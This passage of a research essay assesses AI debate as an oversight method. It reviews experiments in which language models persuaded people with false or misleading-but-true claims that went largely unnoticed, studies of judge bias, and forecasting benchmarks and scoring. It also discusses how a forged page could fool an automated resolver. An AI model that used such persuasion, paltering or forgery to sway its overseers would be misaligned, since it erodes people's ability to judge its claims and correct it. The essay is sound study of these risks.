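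Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. With open models, using a program trained to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

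The false claims seem to have been a by-product of this pressure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, which made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion, which suggests that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and prepared for an average of eight hours, but the models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more. The gap was 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would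 have written in their place.

The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters', sent at about the same speed. This reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims added to the effect. Participants had little idea which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

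Thirteen averages can't prove that the claims changed people's minds, and slowing the AI down changed other things besides the number of claims. But when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues considered claims and words together, the number of claims was the better predictor. Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people they surveyed again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for debate, because a judge usually gives a verdict straight away.

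These findings appear to conflict with the conspiracy experiments. Permission to fabricate did not increase persuasion on political issues, but an instruction to be accurate removed most of the persuasive effect of arguing for a conspiracy. The fabrication test may have been too weak, since permission raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The topics also differed. A model can find plenty of true statements to support either side of most policy questions, so it has little need to invent any. Someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has far fewer true statements to use. If this is right, truth has an advantage when the false side has little genuine evidence and something prevents it from inventing more.

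Both sides in a debate usually have the same word limit, which stops one side from overwhelming the judge with more claims than the other. The limit doesn't help the judge tell which claims are true, and a debater who uses words to correct a false claim has fewer left for its own case.

### Right and wrong answers with money at stake

Political positions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiments on policy could measure the truth of individual claims but not of the conclusion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. In their first experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions covering trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some chatted with a human persuader from a separate group of 354. For each question,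 the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. Much of the gap between right and wrong answers existed before any persuasion, because people working alone already got 70% of the answers right.

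A fairer comparison is how much the persuader changed the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one). The table gives these changes, calculated from each group's average accuracy.

| Persuader | Right answers | Odds of a right answer, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | multiplied by 2.0 |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | divided by 1.9 |
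| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | multiplied by 1.5 |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | divided by 1.4 |

By this measure, truth had almost no advantage with either kind of persuader. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when it argued for the right answer and divided them by 2.2 when it argued for the wrong one. These figures are rough, because when the persuader argued for the right answer, the share of quiz takers who agreed with it should have equalled the share who answered correctly, but for Claude 89% agreed and 82% answered correctly.

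Forecasting questions seem to have narrowed the gap between how often persuaders won agreement for right and wrong answers. Human persuaders won agreement 90% of the time for right answers and 28% for wrong ones without forecasts, and 85% and 35% with them. If forecasts made up a third of the questions, the rates for forecasts alone would have been about 76% and 50%. This doesn't show that true arguments were weaker, because the quiz takers may have had less idea of the answers to the forecasting questions to begin with.

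True claims became somewhat more persuasive relative to false ones as the quiz went on. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. When people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they became less likely to agree with Claude later. They seem to have caught it in a mistake and trusted it less. Human persuaders showed no such decline.

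The two studies comparing AI with human persuaders differ on why AI was more persuasive. Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's success to words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their models used fewer such words than people did, and that adjusting for this difference did not reduce the AI's lead. The quiz chats with Claude were much shorter, with Claude writing about 70 words per question on average, so a confident tone may have mattered more because there was little room for evidence.

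### Truth, track record and bare hints

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the truth advantage more directly. University students answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was really GPT-4.5 arguing for an assigned answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested how persuasive it was.

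In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had little confidence in answering. The adviser always argued against the student's original answer. In the first experiment, it persuaded the student 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment showed no truth advantage in the fifth conversation either.

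Unlike the later conversations, the opening one concerned a question on which the student was very confident, and the adviser had no track record yet. When the two disagreed, the adviser persuaded the student 84% of the time with a right answer and 57% with a wrong one, combining the two experiments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference is large. It suggests that people need some knowledge of their own to tell a good argument from a bad one. Alternatively, the questions people got confidently wrong may have been trick questions, with correct explanations that are unusually convincing once someone points them out.

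A third experiment, with 420 students, replaced some of the conversations with hints that gave an answer without reasons. The hints showed no truth advantage, even on questions where the students were confident. This makes sense, because a hint gives someone who is confidently wrong no more reason to change their mind than someone who is confidently right. The advantage seems to depend on both an argument and a listener who can test it.

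Judges in the hidden-text experiments had not read the story, so they were in much the same position as the students were on the questions they felt least confident about, where truth had no advantage. Verified quotations gave the judges some knowledge to test the arguments against, but quotations from the web would give them much less.

The experiments also tested whether people could learn from the adviser's record. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded them in the fifth conversation.

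| Final question and format | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low confidence, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| High confidence, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High confidence, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| High confidence, hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| High confidence, hint | No | 19% | 16% |

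For the high-confidence questions in the table, the student's original answer was always right and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. Overall, persuasion succeeded 42% of the time with a conversation and 17% of the time with a hint. So the reasoning that helped people recognise a right answer in the opening conversations could also persuade them to give one up.

The adviser's record mattered only when students learned the correct answers. Even then, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students on a question they were unsure about. Without that feedback, such an adviser was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. In a fourth experiment, which again gave feedback, participants trusted AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against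 65%).

These students learned little without feedback, whereas the people in the quiz experiment became more resistant to Claude's wrong answers, perhaps because they already knew more. The quiz takers would have got 70% of the answers right alone, compared with about 50% for the students, so they had more chances to catch the persuader in an error. Choosing questions that the students had answered confidently but wrongly would have made errors even harder for them to catch. A judge in a debate about dishwashers would have no answer key and little knowledge of water consumption, so they would have trouble learning which debater to trust.

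### Misleading people with true statements

Even a judge who could recognise every false claim might reach the wrong conclusion. In the first three conspiracy experiments, most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was accurate, even when it had permission to lie. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

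Psychologists use the term paltering for creating a false impression with true statements. A persuader can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or put two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. This works much like quoting five pages out of a hundred, except that each statement can be true as well as authentic.

Truth still had a small advantage when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate. The researchers compared conversations in which it promoted a conspiracy theory with those in which it argued against one but would also have been willing to promote it. Arguing against a theory moved belief by about 3 points more, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The advantage probably reflects the shortage of genuine evidence for most conspiracy theories, and it could be smaller on a question with plenty of true statements on both sides.

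The instruction also required GPT-4o to leave out claims that it knew or suspected were false, which a string match cannot enforce. A model can follow such an instruction only as far as it can tell what is true, and that will be hardest on the questions where a supervisor most needs help.

A debater arguing that washing up by hand uses less water could mislead the judge with accurate figures by comparing a thirty-year-old dishwasher with an unusually careful person at the sink. An opponent could expose this without disputing either figure, by pointing out the dishwasher's age and giving the water consumption of a new one. The judge would then have to decide which dishwasher and which person at the sink the question is about.

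## Forecasts and other questions with no known answer when the judge decides

Someone with a water meter could settle the dishwasher question for one machine and one sink, but nobody could have settled who would win Brazil's match against Norway at the 2026 World Cup before it was played. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four leading language models searched the web and forecast every match of the tournament. For Brazil against Norway, one model gave Brazil a 55% chance, a draw 25% and Norway 20%, and mentioned Brazil's deeper squad. All four made Brazil the favourite, but Norway won 2–1.

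A judge who is sure of a fact still has to decide how well it predicts an event that hasn't happened. A debater arguing for Brazil could have quoted a reliable newspaper on the depth of the squad. The quotation would have passed a string match, and the newspaper would have been right. But if the team with the deeper squad wins 60% of the matches that have a winner, a judge who knows only that Brazil has the deeper squad should put 60% on Brazil, and a better source for the same fact would not raise that figure.

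The case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Before Norway played Brazil, however, a debater could argue that either team would win without lying, because both outcomes were possible. Debaters could still lie about the evidence or exaggerate what followed from it. The judge therefore has to estimate the probability that the evidence supports, since a verdict of "Brazil" would be the same whether Brazil's chance of winning was 55% or 95%.

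### Scoring a probability

Once the event has happened or failed to happen, two common rules turn the judge's probability into a score. In both, lower is better:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a judge gives an event a 70% chance. If it happens, the Brier score is 0.3², or 0.09, and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.7), or 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.7², or 0.49, and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.3), or 1.20.

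Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who wants the best score should state the probability it really believes, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. The table shows the average scores for events that happen 70% of the time.

| Judge says | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
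| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the judge scores best on average by forecasting 70%. Forecasting 90% is no better than forecasting 50% every time under the Brier score, and it is worse under the logarithmic score. Even the best judge has an average Brier score of 0.21 rather than 0, because the outcome is uncertain.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that proper scores reward sharpness as well as calibration, meaning probabilities near 0 or 1 when the evidence justifies them. The naive judge who stayed at 50% after hearing two advocates was well calibrated but not sharp.

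### What a perfect judge would give the true side

To calculate the agent score difference, an experimenter has to know which side argued for the true answer, and in a forecast nobody knows this until the event resolves. Suppose an event has probability p, the judge says exactly p, and both debaters are copies of one model whose arguments the judge reads in a single transcript. If the event happens, the side arguing for it turns out to be the true one, and the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). If it doesn't happen, the other side is the true one, and the difference has the same size with a minus sign. On average:

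expected agent score difference = p × ln(p/(1 − p)) − (1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.7, the true side outscores the false side by 0.85 in seven cases out of ten and trails by 0.85 in the other three, for an average lead of 0.34. The last column of the next table gives roughly how many independent questions an experimenter would need for the average lead to be two standard errors above zero.

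| Probability of the event | Expected agent score difference | True side loses | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% of the time | no number is enough |
| 60% | 0.08 | 40% | about 100 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 30% | about 20 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 20% | about 7 |

On a forecasting question or another question with no known answer, a judge can side with the answer that turns out to be wrong without having made a mistake, unlike in the hidden-text experiments. A single outcome is therefore very weak evidence about the debate, and a small truth advantage may simply mean that the questions were unpredictable.

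Comparing two protocols takes far more questions than showing that truth has some advantage. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give the example of distinguishing a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. If every event really has a 70% chance, the gap in average Brier score is only 0.01 and would take about 340 questions to reach two standard errors.

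Another weakness of the agent score difference, obvious with forecasts, is that it rises when the judge is overconfident. If an event has probability p and the judge says q, the expected difference is (2p − 1) × ln(q/(1 − q)), which keeps growing as q rises when p is above 50%. For an event with a 70% chance, a judge who says 99% produces a difference of 1.84, more than five times that of a judge who correctly says 70%, although the overconfident judge's logarithmic score is more than twice as bad. The version based on the Brier score has the same flaw. An experimenter who chose between debate protocols by this measure alone could end up with the one that makes judges most overconfident. For forecasts, a better measure is how much a debate improves the judge's own Brier or logarithmic score compared with judging without the debate.

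### Models that discuss their forecasts

No one appears to have published an experiment that scores a judge's forecasts after an adversarial debate. The quiz by Liu and colleagues included forecasts, but each quiz taker heard only one persuader. The closest experiments are cooperative, so they can't show whether the false side is harder to argue.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes/no questions from a tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions all resolved after the models' training data ended and before the analysis. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and gave a new forecast. The group's answer was the median of the new forecasts.

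Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. For each question, the researchers had a model summarise comments on the Metaculus website into three separate pieces of information. In some groups every member received all three pieces, and in others each member received a different one. The table gives the average logarithmic scores.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
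|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The one significant gain is small. The score improved from 0.501 to 0.481, which corresponds to raising the typical probability placed on what happened from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having run four tests, and a simple correction would raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.07.

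The researchers had expected discussion to help most when each member knew something different. This condition is also the closest to a debate on the web, where each side may find pages that the other has missed. But the extra information didn't significantly improve forecasts even before discussion, so the models probably had little useful information to pool. The experiment therefore can't show whether discussion would help when one member has decisive evidence.

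In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanged short chat messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. One of the four studies covered 44 World Cup events: the winners of the 12 groups and of the 32 knockout matches. For each event, the researchers collected 12 separate forecasts and four group forecasts before that round of the tournament began. They gave the models only the team names and the format, and the models couldn't search the web.

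The average group forecast was more accurate than the average separate forecast in 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). It was also statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, even though its bettors had a year's more news. But Google's model working alone was more accurate than the groups. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have known this in advance, since the same model was the weakest of the three in two of their other studies.

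Discussion may have helped here mainly by making the groups more confident in the favourites, rather than by improving their reasoning. The market's favourites won 35 of the 44 events, and Ding and colleagues found that all four of their models were underconfident over the same tournament, with their top picks winning more often than forecast. Greater confidence in the favourites would therefore have improved the groups' scores in this World Cup but worsened them in one with more upsets. Forty-four events from a single tournament can't rule this explanation out.

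Both teams found no benefit when a model conferred with copies of itself, although Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this on counting and peer review, not on forecasts. That may be a problem for debate, which often uses two copies of one model. Assigning the copies opposite sides forces them to look for different arguments, so this might restore some of the missing variety. But it would also require one copy to defend a probability higher than its own estimate.

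An experiment could avoid this by having the debaters argue about a number. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes a formal scheme in which someone proposes a probability and others argue that it should be higher or lower. Participants vote on the arguments rather than directly on the change, so nobody can move the forecast without giving a reason. In an AI debate, one side could argue that the chance is above 60% and the other that it is below. This would help the judge decide whether to say 55% or 70%, but a single outcome would still not show which side was right.

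### How good AI forecasters have become

In February, Metaculus (2026) wrote that humans still outperformed AI models at forecasting, and projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. But in July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had already caught up with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Earlier in the summer, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning it, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

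A Cup has only about fifty questions, and much of the ranking comes down to luck. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests, and explains that "parity" means statistically indistinguishable. Still, a human judging a debate on a forecasting question may now face debaters that forecast at least as well as the best people, which is the situation debate was designed for.

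Debate is also harder to justify on such questions because simpler methods exist. A judge can look up a market price, which *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses as its standard of comparison. In the World Cup experiment of Ding and colleagues, the betting market had a Brier score of 0.469 and the best model 0.471. (These scores add up the squared errors on three outcomes, so giving each outcome a third would score 0.667.) The four models chose the same favourite in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for the first-named team followed the market's almost exactly. They disagreed only on matches that were nearly even, so the disagreement didn't mean one had found something the others had missed.

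Developers can also train a model on outcomes with a proper scoring rule, which rewards it for reporting its actual probability estimates. If outcomes arrive soon and are recorded accurately, a second model is less necessary for exposing exaggeration. Debate would be most useful where outcomes arrive too late for this training. Questions that resolve within months would then be useful mainly for testing debate. If debate doesn't improve a judge's forecasts on them, there is little reason to trust it on questions that resolve in decades.

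Some questions that matter to a supervisor never get an outcome, such as the conditional question of how a new law would affect crime, if the law doesn't pass. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom the blog's author interviewed expected the systems to improve gradually on conditional questions, but thought the systems were still worse at them than the top superforecasters.

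### When a program decides what happened

A forecast can be scored only after someone establishes whether the event took place. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated this. In autumn 2025 their system wrote 1,499 questions based on news articles and company forecasts. In January 2026, three AI agents searched the web for the answer to each question, and a fourth broke ties. The agents disagreed on 131 questions.

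An expert forecaster then worked out the answers to 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The system had made four errors. It had recorded two outcomes the wrong way round and answered two questions that it should have cancelled because the necessary data didn't exist. The researchers estimate from this check that the error rate is 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. That is good for a cheap automatic system, though the company was assessing its own product.

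Even rare errors in recorded outcomes can worsen a confident judge's score. A judge who says 99% about events that happen 99% of the time should have an average logarithmic score of about 0.06, where lower is better. If the system records 2% of outcomes incorrectly, the average rises to about 0.15, and the judge would score better by saying 97%. A model trained on these records would learn to be underconfident.

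Systematic errors would do more damage. The three main agents tended to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source, and on their own they would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions. A program that resolves questions this way searches the same web as the debaters. If a false report deceives both the judge and the resolver, the judge will receive a good score for believing it. A forger with a stake in the result would then need only to mislead the resolver, and the deep-research experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that one convincing page might be enough.

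Only 29% of the system's questions resolved as yes. A judge who put the chance of yes at 29% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.21 without reading any evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models tested, scored 0.134. In a debate on these questions, the side arguing for "no" would be right about seven times out of ten, so a judge who always favoured that side would seem good at finding the truth. Experimenters would need to compare the judge's score after a debate with the score for always stating the base rate.

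Researchers can avoid waiting by testing models on events that have already happened, as Schneider and Schramm did. Xu and colleagues warn that the answer can leak into such tests, either because the model saw it in training or because a search returns a page from after the forecast date. Leaks would be especially misleading in a debate, because the side with the true answer could quote the outcome, which would make the test close to a hidden-text debate again.

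Some outcomes are too far away for any of this to help. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of common colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but systems that use the same pages could all be wrong together, as the four World Cup models were about Brazil. One of the AI forecasters added that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the whole population, so even in 2040 nobody may be able to tell which forecast was right.

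### Questions that never resolve

A debate about a moral dilemma can never be scored against an outcome. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, replaced the true answer with the answer the debater itself would give. They argue that lying means defending something one believes to be false, so comparing how well a debater argues for and against its own belief tests whether lying is harder.

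They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models for their opinion on each one five times. They treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated each other on these, arguing for both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

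All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinions could explain the result equally well. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models debated or which side each took. If the judge shares most of the debaters' moral views, which is likely for models trained in similar ways, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's belief. It would win more often even if its arguments were no better.

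Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its belief, without saying which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. If these arguments were better and still lost, something other than their quality probably decided the debates. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, and they acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

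Speaking order also affected the results. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Because the questions had no known answers, the researchers couldn't detect this bias from a drop in the judge's accuracy and could find it only by comparing large numbers of debates.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can decline to choose a winner. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models often chose a neutral answer when they were asked directly and offered one. When the same models judged debates, they usually declared a tie less often than they had chosen the neutral answer. The share of ties depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models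 were debating.

The researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. The stable share of ties doesn't quite prove this, since a judge could declare just as many ties and still change its mind about individual questions. But together with the 84.5% agreement in the other experiment, the stable share suggests that a debate on questions of opinion mostly reveals what the judge already thought.

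For some of the questions, Radharapu and colleagues knew how many people had given each answer, and they compared the models' verdicts with that split. By this standard, if people divide 60 to 40 on a dilemma, the judge's probabilities should too. This measures whether the judge represents public opinion, but the majority opinion can be wrong.

A debater's prior belief can stand in for the truth only as far as the belief is likely to be true. Suppose two copies of one model debate, so that one of them argues for the side the model believes. Let w be the probability that this side wins and b the probability that the belief is correct. If the judge is equally drawn to the model's beliefs whether or not they are correct, then:

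probability that the true side wins = w × b + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

If the sincere debater wins 70% of the time (w = 0.7) and the model's belief is right 80% of the time (b = 0.8), the true side wins 62% of the time. If the model is right only half of the time (b = 0.5), the true side wins half of the time, however strongly the judge favours sincere debaters. If the model is usually wrong, a judge who favours sincere debaters will pick the false side more often than the true one.

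An experiment like Carro and colleagues' can estimate w if it separates the debater's beliefs from the judge's, but it gives no information about b. On forecasting questions, researchers could measure both by recording what a model believes before the debate and waiting for the event. They could then use that estimate of b for a question about 2040 if they assumed that a model that forecasts well over months also forecasts well over decades. For a moral dilemma, they would have no outcomes from which to estimate b.
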